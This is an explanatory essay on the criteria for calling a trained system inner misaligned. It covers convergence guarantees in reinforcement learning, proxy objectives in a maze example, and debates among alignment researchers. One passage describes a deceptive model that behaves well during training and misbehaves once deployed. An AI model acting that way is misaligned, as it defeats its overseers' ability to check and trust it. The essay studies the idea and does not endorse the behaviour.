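# What a well-posed claim of inner misalignment must specify

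## What is a claim of inner misalignment, and why does it need criteria?

Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, call a system inner misaligned when its training aimed it at one objective but it learned to pursue another. The term dates from 2019, and people have since applied it to game-playing programs, language models and even humans. The argument for including humans is that evolution "trained" our ancestors to leave descendants, yet we use contraception.

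Many claims of inner misalignment are incomplete, though they sound like plain statements of fact. "The station is on the left" is incomplete in the same way until the speaker says which way to face. Anyone who calls a system misaligned must have in mind an objective the system was supposed to acquire and some reason to think its training would have led it there, but speakers often state neither.

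### Training by feedback

Engineers train modern machine learning systems rather than writing their rules by hand. They set up a model with a very large number of adjustable values, score its outputs, and use an algorithm that changes the values to improve the score. When the system is an agent that takes a series of actions, such as a robot or a game-playing program, the usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a reward function assigns the scores. In other kinds of training, the score is usually a loss, a measure of error that the algorithm lowers.

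Training produces a policy, the rule by which the system chooses its action or output in each situation. The reward function shapes the policy during training, but the policy runs without it afterwards. So a policy can earn full reward throughout training and later turn out to aim at something other than what the reward was given for.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary agent that learns to find its way through mazes. The reward function gives it 1 if it reaches a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze, the doors happen to be red. These mazes, together with how often each kind appears, make up the training distribution. The agent is then put into mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors, a change in conditions that researchers call a distributional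 shift. It may walk reliably to the blue doors or, just as reliably, to the red objects. We can't tell which from its behavior in training, because "reach a door" and "reach something red" earned the same rewards there. An objective that matches the rewarded one during training but differs from it elsewhere is a proxy.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment", which the field has used since. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the programmers want. Inner alignment means that the objective the trained model works towards matches the training objective. If the programmers wanted the maze agent to leave the building but carelessly rewarded it for reaching any door, including cupboard doors, the fault would be an outer one. If the reward was for reaching doors but the agent learned to seek red things, the fault would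 be an inner one. A single project can have both faults. The 2019 definition of inner alignment covers only mesa-optimisers, which are roughly models that carry out their own search for outputs that score well on some internal objective. Many later writers dropped that restriction.

### How the two-part criterion arose

Quintin Pope, who writes on AI alignment, answered a 2022 internet forum question about the most significant way people had changed their minds over the past year. He said he had become much more optimistic about alignment. His reason was that human values are themselves an inner alignment failure, with respect both to evolution and to the reward circuitry that evolution gave the brain. People do not devote themselves to spreading their genes, and they do not "wirehead" (seek direct stimulation of their reward circuits). But humans are also the only systems known to have human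 values, so inner alignment failure is the only process known to have produced such values. Pope concluded that researchers should ask which failures lead to values that people could live with, instead of treating every such failure as a disaster.

An early reply disputed the inference but not the premise. It argued that the process had produced human values without anyone setting them as a target in advance, so a second run might not produce the same ones. The commenter compared this to firing a gun twice, where nobody should expect the second bullet to hit the first.

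Joe Collman, another participant, was not clear what an inner alignment failure would mean for an individual person, since he could not see what defined the intended goal. Alex Turner, who had read Pope's unpublished drafts and was defending the claim, answered that the standard was the brain's own reward signals. The two argued for several comments over whether those signals set an objective at all. They largely agreed on the facts, accepting that the brain contains feedback signals which reinforce some behaviour over other behaviour and that people do not maximise them. They disagreed over whether this counted as misalignment.

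In his last public reply, Collman wrote that anyone who claims inner misalignment must be able to assert two things. The first is that under certain learning conditions "we expect system x to maximise y in the limit". The second is that x "does not robustly learn to pursue y (rather than a proxy for y)", so under different conditions x no longer maximises y. He believed that the first was missing in the human case.

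He offered this criterion tentatively, saying that "something like" it was needed and that he might be confused. No paper or theorem supports it. He also guessed that the point made little difference to Pope's larger argument beyond the choice of label. He may have underestimated the label's importance, because Pope's reasoning starts from the premise that human values came out of an inner alignment failure, and readers cannot assess what follows from that premise without knowing what would make it true.

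### What each condition excludes

Let C stand for the training conditions: the learning rule, the source of experience and the feedback. Let C′ stand for the changed conditions, y for the target objective and z for a proxy. The two conditions then read:

- First condition: under C, as training continues without end, x comes to maximise y.
- Second condition: x has learned to pursue z instead of y, and so under C′ it does not maximise y.

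A slightly more exact version helps show how different the two are. Let J(π, C) be the average amount of y that a policy π obtains in the situations that C supplies, and let max J(C) be the highest average that any policy could obtain there. Let πₙ be the policy of x after n steps of training, and π\* its policy when training actually stopped.

- First condition: J(πₙ, C) → max J(C) as n → ∞.
- Second condition: J(π\*, C′) < max J(C′), because π\* pursues z.

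The first condition is a prediction about training that nobody will ever complete, and it rests on what is known about the learning rule. The second condition is about the actual system. It contains a "because" that no inequality can express, so a low score alone cannot establish it. As written here, the first condition takes "maximise" to cover only the situations that occur in training. This is the least demanding reading, and other readings would require more.

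Suppose the training mazes contain coins and the agent walks past them. The agent fails to maximise the number of coins it collects, but its feedback never depended on coins, so it did not fail to learn anything the feedback could have taught it. We therefore learn nothing about its training by calling it misaligned with coin-collecting. If the second condition were enough, a chess program would be misaligned with respect to rainfall, and every system would be misaligned with respect to nearly every quantity.

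The first condition also rules out a less obvious case, in which feedback for y exists but training would never lead to y. For example, the reward function might assign 1 to doors, while every door lies to the right and the agent always turns left during training. The agent would then score 0 in every maze, however long training lasted, and have nothing to learn from. Collman had this kind of doubt about people. He thought learning depended on the sampling of trajectories, meaning which sequences of actions and outcomes the learner experiences. Without the right sampling, he saw no reason to expect a system to learn to maximise a signal merely because that signal reinforces its behaviour.

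To see what the second condition adds, suppose the first is met and three agents have all earned full reward in training. Each of the new mazes contains one blue door and one red object, and an attempt ends when the agent reaches either.

| What the agent does in the new mazes | Door reward in training | Door reward in the new mazes | Inner misaligned with respect to doors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the blue door | 1 | 1 | No |
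| Walks to the red object | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Blunders into walls and reaches neither | 1 | 0 | No: a capability failure |

The agent that walks to the blue door has learned what its training aimed at, so it has not failed. The agent that blunders into walls scores as badly as the one that seeks red objects, but it has lost its competence and shows no sign of a rival goal. Collman's parenthesis about a proxy distinguishes these two cases. The answer also depends on which new mazes the speaker has in mind. In larger mazes whose doors were still red, the red-seeking agent would still collect full reward, so nobody would notice a problem.

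Neither condition depends on whether the outcome is good. An agent that faithfully pursues y may still do harm if y was a poor choice, which is a problem of outer alignment. Pursuing a proxy instead may be harmless. Pope's optimism depends on this distinction, since he wanted to treat some inner alignment failures as welcome.

Similar conditions to both of these appear in the 2019 paper. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a mesa-optimiser, given enough training, will eventually score highly on the training objective within the training distribution. They call it pseudo-aligned if its own objective agrees with the training objective on past data but not robustly on future data. In ordinary machine learning, the expectation of a high score needs little defence, because engineers choose the objective and then choose an algorithm meant to improve it. Nobody chose an objective for the brain in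 that way. Writers who applied the term to brains and evolution kept the same expectation, but it now needed a separate argument.

### A word with too many meanings

Others had already complained that the term was loose. In September 2021 Sam Clarke asked on the same forum for arguments that alignment would fail. Clarke was most interested in inner alignment, which some researchers treated as the main problem, but had not come across a rigorous case for it. One respondent objected that many people who worked on inner alignment had never defined it, either mathematically or with clear toy examples of what does and does not count as a failure. Without such a definition, the respondent could not judge whether it was the central problem or a minor one. In the respondent's view, "inner alignment" had become what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called a suitcase word, one that each person packs with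 a private meaning. One person would offer an example, another would deny that it was one, and the discussion would turn to what the term meant. The respondent advised people to avoid the term and look for the different meanings behind it.

Clarke conceded much of this and offered a working definition: a model is inner misaligned if, outside its training distribution, it pursues a different objective from the one it was trained on while keeping most or all of its capabilities. Researchers now often call this goal misgeneralisation. Clarke granted that the definition was not crisp, but pointed out that people agreed on several examples in existing systems. The respondent welcomed the work behind those examples as progress. Clarke captures the second condition well but takes the first for granted in the phrase "the one it was trained on". This matters little for an agent in a maze, since anyone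 can look up its reward function, but Collman and Turner disputed whether a brain has such an objective.

The meanings had diverged so much that people who agreed on everything they saw the red-seeking agent do could still disagree about whether it was inner misaligned. By the 2019 definition, it is inner misaligned only if it runs an internal search guided by an objective of its own. Rohin Shah has used the term more broadly, for an agent that generalises catastrophically and behaves as though it had an objective other than the one we want, whatever goes on inside it. If an agent does as well as possible in its training mazes and fails only in new ones, John Wentworth attributes the failure to the choice of training mazes and counts it as outer. In his usage, an inner failure requires imperfect optimisation, so the fault already shows in training. This could happen if a few of the training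 doors were blue and the engineers stopped training before the agent had learned to find them.

The confusion has lasted. According to the forum's reference entry, *Inner Alignment*, even experienced researchers are often unable to tell inner failures from outer ones. Demski (2021) wrote in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that the theory also lacked an argument that could rule out misaligned mesa-optimisers in cases where one might naively expect to have one. Such an argument would need to start from a definition, so the two complaints are more closely related than they look.

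Turner came to reject the whole scheme. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner (2022) argues against the plan of capturing what people want in a loss function and then getting an AI to care only about that objective, on the grounds that each step involves either a serious but avoidable difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. This is an objection to a strategy for building AI, so someone who accepts all of it can still ask whether a particular system learned to pursue what its training rewarded, and will still have to specify what that question means.

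Collman's two statements leave several things for the speaker to specify. The speaker must say which kinds of learning rule and experience justify expecting a system to come to maximise y, and over which situations it must do so. Training in mazes with red doors fits both "reach a door" and "reach something red", so the speaker must also say what makes one of them the target and the other the proxy. Two further questions are what evidence would show that a system pursues a proxy, and whether that proxy must exist as an objective inside the system. The answers determine whether the criterion can apply to brains, evolution and language models.

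## Under what training conditions does a learner come to maximise an objective?

The first condition is a prediction that, under training conditions C, the system's policy comes to maximise y as training continues indefinitely. In their exchange, Collman contrasted the brain with a reinforcement learning agent, which he said is trained to maximise its total reward. Turner replied that even the artificial agent need not be maximising reward. Training reinforces whatever earned reward, and that leads to maximisation only if a convergence guarantee applies and has had time to take effect, or if the agent finds the best plan by brute force. Researchers have been proving such guarantees for more than thirty years, and the assumptions in these proofs show how much a speaker must know about C to make the prediction.

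### The best policy, the limit and the finished run

People who call a system "trained to maximise reward" may have any of three policies in mind. The first is a best policy, one that obtains max J(C). The rewards and the environment determine it, regardless of training. The second is the limit that πₙ may approach during learning, which depends on the learning rule, the starting point and often luck. The third is π\*, the policy a real run ends with. Every real run stops after finitely many steps, so π\* may still be far from any such limit.

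The first condition is that the limit obtains as much y as the best policy. We can't infer this from the reward function alone, because the reward function determines only what the best policy would be. We also can't infer from this condition how good π\* is, because a training process can be certain to reach the optimum eventually and still be far from it when training stops.

### The same rewards, explored in three ways

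Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right. Left always gives a reward of 1 and right always gives a reward of 2. The agent estimates each option's value as the average reward that option has given so far. Both estimates start at 0, and when they tie the agent goes left. The best policy is to go right every time.

A purely greedy agent, which always takes the option with the higher estimate, never discovers this. The initial tie is broken in favour of left, so the agent receives 1 and raises its estimate for left to 1. Its estimate for right is still 0, so it goes left every time after that. The process has converged, but on a policy that earns half the available reward.

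Now let the agent choose at random with probability 1/t at step t, with an even chance of each option, and follow its estimates the rest of the time. Until it has tried right, its chance of doing so at step t is 1/(2t). The probability that it has still not tried right after T steps is

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/6) ⋯ (1 − 1/(2T)) ≈ 1/√(πT).

The probability that the agent has not yet tried right is about 5.6% after 100 steps and 0.56% after 10,000, and it falls towards zero. With probability 1, therefore, the agent eventually tries right, receives 2, and favours right from then on. Its random choices become rarer over time, so its expected reward per step approaches 2.

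If the agent instead explores with probability 1/t², its chance of trying right shrinks much faster, and the corresponding product does not fall to zero:

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/8)(1 − 1/18) ⋯ = sin(π/√2) / (π/√2) ≈ 0.36.

Half of such agents try going right on the first step, and a few more try it soon afterwards. About 36% never try it and always go left.

| Chance of a random choice at step t | Probability of ever trying right | Expected reward per step in the limit | Does the first condition hold? |
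|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 1/t | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1/t² | about 0.64 | about 1.64 | No |

The two exploring agents differ because one's chances of experimenting, 1/(2t), add up to infinity, while the other's, 1/(2t²), add up to only about 0.82. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, an agent with a finite total will almost surely stop experimenting at some point.

All three agents have the same reward function and update their estimates in the same way, but they experience different actions. This is why Collman emphasised the sampling of trajectories when he raised his doubts about the brain. The reward for going right can shape a policy only if the agent sometimes goes right, so someone who knew the rewards but not the exploration rule could not predict what any of these agents would learn.

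Like the maze agent that always turned left, the greedy agent would not have come to maximise its payoff with any amount of training, so the first condition rules out calling it inner misaligned with the payoff. The agent exploring at rate 1/t² is a less clear case, because Collman wrote that "we expect" the system to maximise y, and a 64% chance may or may not be enough for that. A careful speaker would say whether the expectation is meant to hold with probability 1, in most runs, or on average.

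### Guarantees for learners that keep a table

The classical guarantee covers Q-learning, a method for an agent that moves among a finite number of states and has a finite number of actions. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. The entry estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less: the agent multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. After taking a in s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it updates the entry:

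Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)],

where the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. The step size α controls how far the new experience moves the old estimate.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that with probability 1 every entry converges to its correct value. They assumed the following:

- The rewards are bounded.
- The table has a separate entry for every pair of state and action.
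- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number.

Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the last requirement. Their sum is infinite, so an estimate can move any distance from a bad initial guess, and the sum of their squares is finite, so random fluctuations in the rewards average out.

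Watkins and Dayan called the infinite repetition of every state and action the "most important condition". They added that, when outcomes are random, no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition. In the left/right example, trying right once was enough only because right always gave a reward of 2. If right gave 0 or 4 with equal probability, an agent might receive 0 on its first try, estimate the value of right as 0 and never try it again.

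However, the theorem is about the table, not the agent's behaviour. The table would still converge if the agent always chose its actions at random. Picking the highest entry in each state would then give the best policy, but the agent itself would collect no more reward than when it started. Whether the first condition holds for such a system depends on whether "its policy" means the random choice of actions or the policy in the table.

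Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, found conditions under which the behaviour converges too. They called an exploration rule "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" if the agent takes every action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, and in the limit always takes the action with the highest estimate. They proved that under such a rule SARSA(0), a close relative of Q-learning, converges to both the correct values and an optimal policy. The proof again requires a table and suitable step sizes, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. One rule that qualifies is to explore with probability c/n on the nth visit to a state, where c is between 0 and 1. This is close to the 1/t rule from the example, but the agent keeps a separate count for each state. With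 a single count for the whole environment, the agent might have almost stopped exploring by the time it reached a remote state.

Learners that never reduce their exploration also converge, but to a policy that takes the exploration into account. In a three-state example from Singh and colleagues, an agent must choose between two actions. The first is slightly better for an agent that makes no random moves, worth 75.8 against 74.9. If the agent makes a random move half of the time, the second is better, at 58.8 against 58.6, because the first leads to a place where a random move can greatly reduce the agent's reward. Singh and colleagues showed that learners that pick actions by rank, with fixed probabilities, learn the best policy for an agent that will keep making such moves. The objective such a learner comes to maximise is the total reward it gets while still making random moves, so calling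 it simply "total reward" would misdescribe it.

These theorems give sufficient conditions, but a learner may succeed without meeting them. Singh and colleagues point out that purely greedy learning had produced the best backgammon program of the time, as well as strong systems for scheduling space shuttle work and controlling lifts. In such cases, the evidence that training leads towards the objective comes from experiments.

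### Guarantees for policy gradient methods

Much of today's reinforcement learning, including most of what developers use on language models, adjusts the policy directly. Policy gradient methods work out which small change to the policy's parameters would raise average reward most steeply, and then make that change. In the simplest version, each action in each state has its own number θ(s, a), and a formula called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities, with higher numbers giving higher probabilities. The gradient for a single number is then

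d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

Here d(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s, with later steps discounted, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a there. The advantage A(s, a) measures how much better a is than the policy's usual choice in that state. Because the three quantities are multiplied, an excellent action has almost no effect on learning if the policy rarely reaches the state or rarely takes the action.

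For a long time, theorists could say only that policy gradient methods reach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The policy at that point need not be the best one, or even a good one. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) shows that if an environment pays reward in only a few states and the policy visits none of them, the gradient is zero however bad the policy is. The paper also analyses a corridor of H + 2 states in which the agent has four actions and gives the useful one a probability below 1/4 everywhere. For long corridors the gradient is smaller than (1/3)^(H/4), while the policy's shortfall grows roughly in proportion to H. Other algorithms, designed to explore systematically, solve the same corridor in a reasonable number of steps. The difficulty therefore comes from using this learning rule on this task, and describing the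 task alone would not fully explain it.

Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless proved that the softmax method converges to the best policy if it has a separate parameter for each state and action, exact gradients and small enough steps, and if training episodes can start in every state. They left open whether it still converges without that last condition. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) then showed that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of steps. A literature review in *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (Chen, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) reports that, in the worst cases, this constant grows exponentially with the number of states and with how far ahead the agent must look.

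Exact gradients are a strong assumption, because computing one requires knowing what every action would have earned. In practice, agents estimate the gradient from actions chosen by their current policy. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, showed that estimating the gradient this way can reverse the ranking of methods. They compared plain softmax gradients with a variant called the natural policy gradient, mostly in problems with a single state and fixed rewards. The natural version converges far faster with exact gradients, but when the agent samples its own actions, it has a positive probability of settling permanently on an inferior action.

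To explain this, Mei and colleagues imagined an agent that keeps sampling one inferior action and asked how quickly the total probability of its other actions shrinks. If it shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^a for some a > 1, the agent has a positive chance of never trying another action again. Under the plain softmax method it shrinks at the rate 1/t, which is just slow enough that the agent returns to the alternatives. The left/right agents differed in the same way, but their designer chose the exploration schedule, whereas here it results from the learning rule. Mei and colleagues note that two widely used algorithms, TRPO and PPO, derive from the natural policy gradient. They offer their result as an explanation for why, in practice, the same algorithm succeeds with one random seed and fails with another.

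*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) later proved that the plain method converges to the best action with a constant step size, even though it learns only from its own samples. A bandit is a problem, like the left/right choice, in which each action affects only its immediate reward. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the proof to constant steps of any size, as long as no two actions have the same average reward. The 2024 paper lists extending its result to full reinforcement learning, where actions also have later consequences, as future work.

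### Why deep networks fall outside most guarantees

Most of these proofs rely on separate parameters for each situation, so that changing the parameters for one does not affect the others. A deep network uses the same parameters in every situation, so an update that improves its behaviour in one can worsen it in another. Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without a table. A network may also be unable to represent the best policy, in which case the first condition, read strictly, is false from the start, and the speaker would have to weaken it to "the best policy that this network can represent".

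Theorists have extended convergence results part of the way from tabular policies to neural networks. Chen and colleagues prove fast convergence for policies that score each action by a weighted sum of fixed features, even with infinitely many states and actions. A deep network, by contrast, learns its features during training. The proof also assumes that each policy is evaluated exactly and that the features are rich enough to express its values, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption will not always hold in practice. Their method includes a penalty for moving away from a reference distribution over actions, so the policy comes to optimise reward and penalty combined, which is a different y from reward alone. Developers often add a similar penalty when they train language models.

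In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied how the starting policy affects what can be learned from a reward function. They considered a simplified language model that answers a single prompt, with fixed features and exact gradients. They proved that if a mediocre answer starts out more probable than the best one, training can concentrate on the mediocre answer and stall there for an arbitrarily long time. Rewarding the mediocre answer less than it deserves can then bring the policy to good answers sooner.

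They also compared two reward functions that differ only on answers the initial policy is very unlikely to give. Over a run of fixed length, training on either produces nearly the same policy. The result does not extend to infinitely long training, because the longer the run, the more improbable those answers must be for the proof to work. But every real run is finite, so two objectives with quite different best policies can still lead to nearly the same trained policy. Shang and colleagues conclude that the effectiveness of a reward function depends heavily on how it interacts with the initial policy and the learning algorithm. Their conclusion, which they reach from the mathematics of language model training, is close to Collman's.

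Anyone who claims that the first condition holds for a deep network is therefore usually extrapolating from experience. The extrapolation may be quite safe if reward has climbed steadily in many similar runs and levelled off near its maximum. It is much weaker if the system has never earned any reward on the task.

### When every answer earns zero

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, created that situation deliberately. Their task uses a star graph, a network of numbered points in which several separate paths lead out from a centre. The language model receives a list of the connections and must give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. It earns a reward only if its final answer is correct. In the hard version, which has ten paths of ten points each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced a correct answer during training.

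They tried four training methods. The plainest, Dr. GRPO, samples five answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When all five score zero, none is above average and the parameters do not move. The other three methods were meant to help when correct answers are rare:

- VinePPO estimates how much each step of the reasoning changed the chance of success.
- Progress Rewards does the same but measures success with a second model, called a prover.
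- Best-of-N aware finetuning rewards the model for getting at least one answer right in several attempts, which encourages variety.

All four methods ended with a success rate of zero. VinePPO can distinguish good steps from bad ones only if some attempts succeed, and none did. For Progress Rewards, Prakash and Buvanesh also tried provers that could already solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. These provided a signal on half or more of the reasoning steps, but the model still failed and often degenerated into repeating words or characters. They suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained. All four methods worked on small graphs with three paths of three points, which the model could solve about 20% of the time before training, so a simple programming error is unlikely to explain the failures.

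Prakash and Buvanesh then changed only the training data. When they mixed the hard graphs with an equal number of graphs that had five paths of five points, plain Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard ones. Not all easier graphs helped. With two paths of five points, the model often learned to explore only two branches before answering. With five paths of two points, it learned to look the answer up in the list of connections. In both cases it learned to solve the easy graphs but still failed on the hard ones. Mixing all four kinds of graph also worked, so an engineer does not have to guess the right difficulty.

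The experiment covers one small model and one artificial task, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the results extend to mathematics or programming. Its runs were also finite. A language model ordinarily gives every possible answer a probability above zero, and that probability stays fixed as long as the parameters do, so endless sampling would eventually produce a correct path. Unlimited training may therefore achieve more than any observed run did, but the first success might take impractically long. Until then, the plain method has nothing to learn from if it trains on the hard graphs alone. It would be odd to say that this training had aimed the model at finding paths and that the model had learned a proxy instead. The same scoring rule and algorithm did teach it to find paths once the mixture included suitable easier graphs.

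## Over which situations must the objective be maximised in the limit?

Suppose optimisation succeeds, meaning that the agent explores enough, its policy converges, and no other policy would obtain more y. "More y" still means more on average across situations, so the first condition is incomplete until the speaker says which situations count and how common each is. Whether the red-seeking maze agent maximises the door reward in the limit depends on whether mazes with blue doors count.

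Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth argued over this in the comments on Wentworth's *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020). They were discussing outer alignment, but both had to decide which data an "optimal" model must be optimal on. Anyone who asserts the first condition has to decide this too.

### Wentworth's two cases

Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper, defines outer alignment in the limit of perfect training and infinite data. An objective is outer aligned if all models that are optimal for it in that limit are aligned with what people want. The definition leaves out the learning rule and the network because Hubinger wants to judge the objective on its own.

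Wentworth's argument goes as follows:

1. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, where the expectation is over the training distribution.
2. An objective is outer aligned if every policy that is optimal in this sense also behaves well once deployed.
3. Suppose that training produces a policy that behaves badly in deployment.
4. If that policy is optimal, then an optimal policy behaves badly, and outer alignment has failed.
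5. If it is not optimal, a better policy existed and the training process did not find it, so optimisation has failed.

If the objective is outer aligned, bad behaviour can come only from imperfect optimisation. Wentworth would therefore count the red-seeking maze agent's failure as an outer one, and he likewise classes birth control as an outer failure in the case of evolution. The argument does not depend on what goes on inside the policy, so it applies equally to a virus that spreads well among the rodents of one island and badly on the mainland.

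The steps are valid, but the conclusion depends heavily on the words "over the training distribution" in the first step. A deceptive model recognises that it is in training and behaves well until deployment. If such a model earns the maximum reward in training, Wentworth counts this as an outer failure, since a harmful policy maximised the objective. Hubinger counts deception as an inner failure in every case. A deceptive model has to misbehave on some input, and his infinite data would include that input, so the model would not be optimal. They could agree on everything the model does and still classify it differently, because they judge optimality on different data.

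Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that Wentworth's definition would make almost every failure an outer one. No training environment matches the real world exactly, so any problem that first appears in deployment would count as a fault in the objective. Wentworth replied that the environments need not be identical, as long as the training procedure can handle the kinds of shift people care about. In a later update to the post, he said he now thought Hubinger and Ngo were using "outer alignment" in a way that ignores generalisation errors. He restated his claim to say that outer alignment, full optimisation and no generalisation error together guarantee alignment. The red-seeking agent fits this version because its failure is a generalisation error, which requires no fault in the objective or the optimiser.

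### Infinite data from where?

Wentworth objected to Hubinger's definition on the grounds that generalisation error comes from a difference between two sources of data, so more data from one source does not remove it. A million more mazes with red doors, for example, would still contain no blue ones. Hubinger answered that by "infinite data" he meant all the training data and all the deployment data. In supervised learning, where each training input comes with a correct answer, he thought the proportions should not matter, because a perfect model is right on every input, however rare. For reinforcement learning, he would require the best policy for the agent's deployment environment.

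Wentworth argued that the proportions matter. He imagined a system trained to tell from MRI scans whether patients have cancer. A scan does not contain enough information to be certain, so in unlimited data the same image would appear many times, sometimes from a patient with cancer and sometimes from one without. The system has to give the same answer each time, and the best answer is whichever is right more often.

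Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of patients with a certain scan have cancer in the training hospital and 60% in the hospital that later uses the system. Suppose also that the scan is equally common in both hospitals and that a missed cancer and a false alarm are equally bad. If a share d of the data comes from the second hospital, the proportion of patients with this scan who have cancer is 0.3 + 0.3d. The best diagnosis changes to cancer when this proportion passes one half, at d = 2/3. Wentworth had mentioned 25% and 98% as possible shares of training data, and one is below this threshold while the other is above it.

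| Share of data from the training hospital | Patients with cancer, given this scan | Best single answer | Error rate of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | No cancer | 30% |
| 98% | 30.6% | No cancer | 30.6% |
| 25% | 52.5% | Cancer | 47.5% |
| 0% | 60% | Cancer | 40% |

"All the data from both hospitals" therefore does not determine an optimal model. Wentworth pointed out that the data could include infinitely many cases from each hospital while the share from deployment shrinks to zero, in which case the optimum in the limit would be the training optimum.

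Hubinger's view holds for the mazes. An agent that can see the doors' colour can go to red doors in one maze and blue doors in another without doing worse in either. If blue doors have any chance of appearing, the best policy reaches them, whether that chance is 1% or 50%. Frequencies matter when the system cannot tell two cases apart, or when it treats them alike for some other reason. Wentworth argued that real learners constantly treat cases alike even when they could tell them apart, because their sense of what is similar is mostly built in or learned without labels. If so, the scans are a better model of practice than the mazes.

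How the distribution shifts also matters. The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) includes a category of shifts in which some inputs become more or less common but the chance of each answer, given the input, stays the same. If the second hospital saw this scan more often, with the chance of cancer still at 30%, "no cancer" would remain the best answer. In the example, however, that chance has risen to 60%. A standard correction is to weight each training case by how common it is in deployment relative to training. Here the cases with cancer would get a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2 and the others 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57, so the weighted training data would favour "cancer". Calculating those weights requires information about the second hospital.

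### Actual inputs and possible ones

Hubinger's limit requires a model to be optimal on all the data it ever encounters. Ngo objected that any model encounters only finitely many inputs, so a table listing the right answer to each of them would be optimal, whatever it contained for other inputs. He assumed Hubinger meant every input the model *could* encounter. Hubinger rejected this reading because it relies on a counterfactual and is harder to define. He required only that the model give the best answer to every input it actually receives, at any time.

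Another commenter doubted that this met the objection. A table of memorised answers always scores perfectly on a finite set of data, yet it does not seem to be *trying* to do what people want. Hubinger meant "aligned" in that sense. If memorisation never counts as aligned, no objective can pass Hubinger's test, because the table will always be among the optimal models.

Restricting the criterion to actual inputs would be awkward, because Collman's second statement is about what the system does "under different conditions", which may never arise. If the maze agent is scrapped before anyone paints a door blue, it has been optimal on every input it received, but it is still true that it would have gone to the red objects had a door been blue. A claim of inner misalignment must therefore refer to possible situations and specify which ones.

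A usable claim cannot require the objective to be maximised over all situations. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning and agency, commented on Hubinger's definitions that it is unclear what performing "well" off-distribution would mean. She noted that, by the "no free lunch" theorems, no agent can do very well there unless something still constrains the distribution. For example, suppose the training data have no bearing on ten yes-or-no questions. There are 1,024 possible sets of correct answers, and any rule for answering gets five right on average across them, but for one of those sets it gets all ten wrong. A critic who may choose C′ freely can therefore find conditions under which any given system fails, including one that learned exactly what its training aimed at.

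Engineers who want a guarantee under changed conditions first restrict which changes it must cover. In distributionally robust optimisation, which Liu and colleagues also describe, they specify a set of distributions, called the uncertainty set, and train the model to do as well as possible on the worst distribution in it. "Robustly" then has a definite meaning relative to that set.

For a language model, even the distribution is hard to describe. *Prediction can be outer aligned at optimum*, a forum post that builds on Hubinger's definition, notes that optimal performance requires both a loss function and a distribution on which to evaluate it, and that the text used to train GPT-3 is tiny compared with all the prompts it could receive. The post considers several ways to extend the data. One is to ask how humans would continue the text if they became very good at predicting it. Another is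 to take all the futures that quantum chance allows from some past moment, keep those in which someone trained the same model on the same data, and score the model on the text that researchers in those futures held back. A commenter thought that only the human standard was feasible. These proposed definitions of "optimal" may give different best continuations for an unusual prompt.

### The dilemma for the criterion

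Suppose "maximise y" in the first condition covers every situation in a stated range, including those in C′. The limiting policy then obtains as much y under C′ as any policy can, so it cannot fail the second condition. Then only a system whose training stopped early can be inner misaligned, which is again Wentworth's conclusion.

This reading also excludes the standard example, the maze agent that walks to red objects. The first condition would require that endless training in mazes with red doors also make the agent go to blue doors. Nothing in that training makes this likely, so the condition is unsupported at best, and the agent would not count as inner misaligned with respect to doors.

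Suppose instead that the limit covers only the training distribution. The first condition is then easy to meet, but "reach something red" meets it too. Write J_door and J_red for the average amounts of each reward. If the door is the only red thing in every training maze, then for any policy π

J_door(π, C) = J_red(π, C).

Whatever maximises one objective also maximises the other. Someone could reverse the accusation and say that the agent was supposed to seek red things, and that it has learned a proxy if it walks to a blue door. The two conditions, as stated, fit this claim just as well.

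More information about the training run would not help. Two runs could start with the same parameters and random numbers but use different reward functions, one for doors and the other for red things. If both functions give the same rewards throughout training, the updates are also the same and the runs produce identical agents. An agent that walks to red objects has then failed to learn the first objective but has learned the second perfectly.

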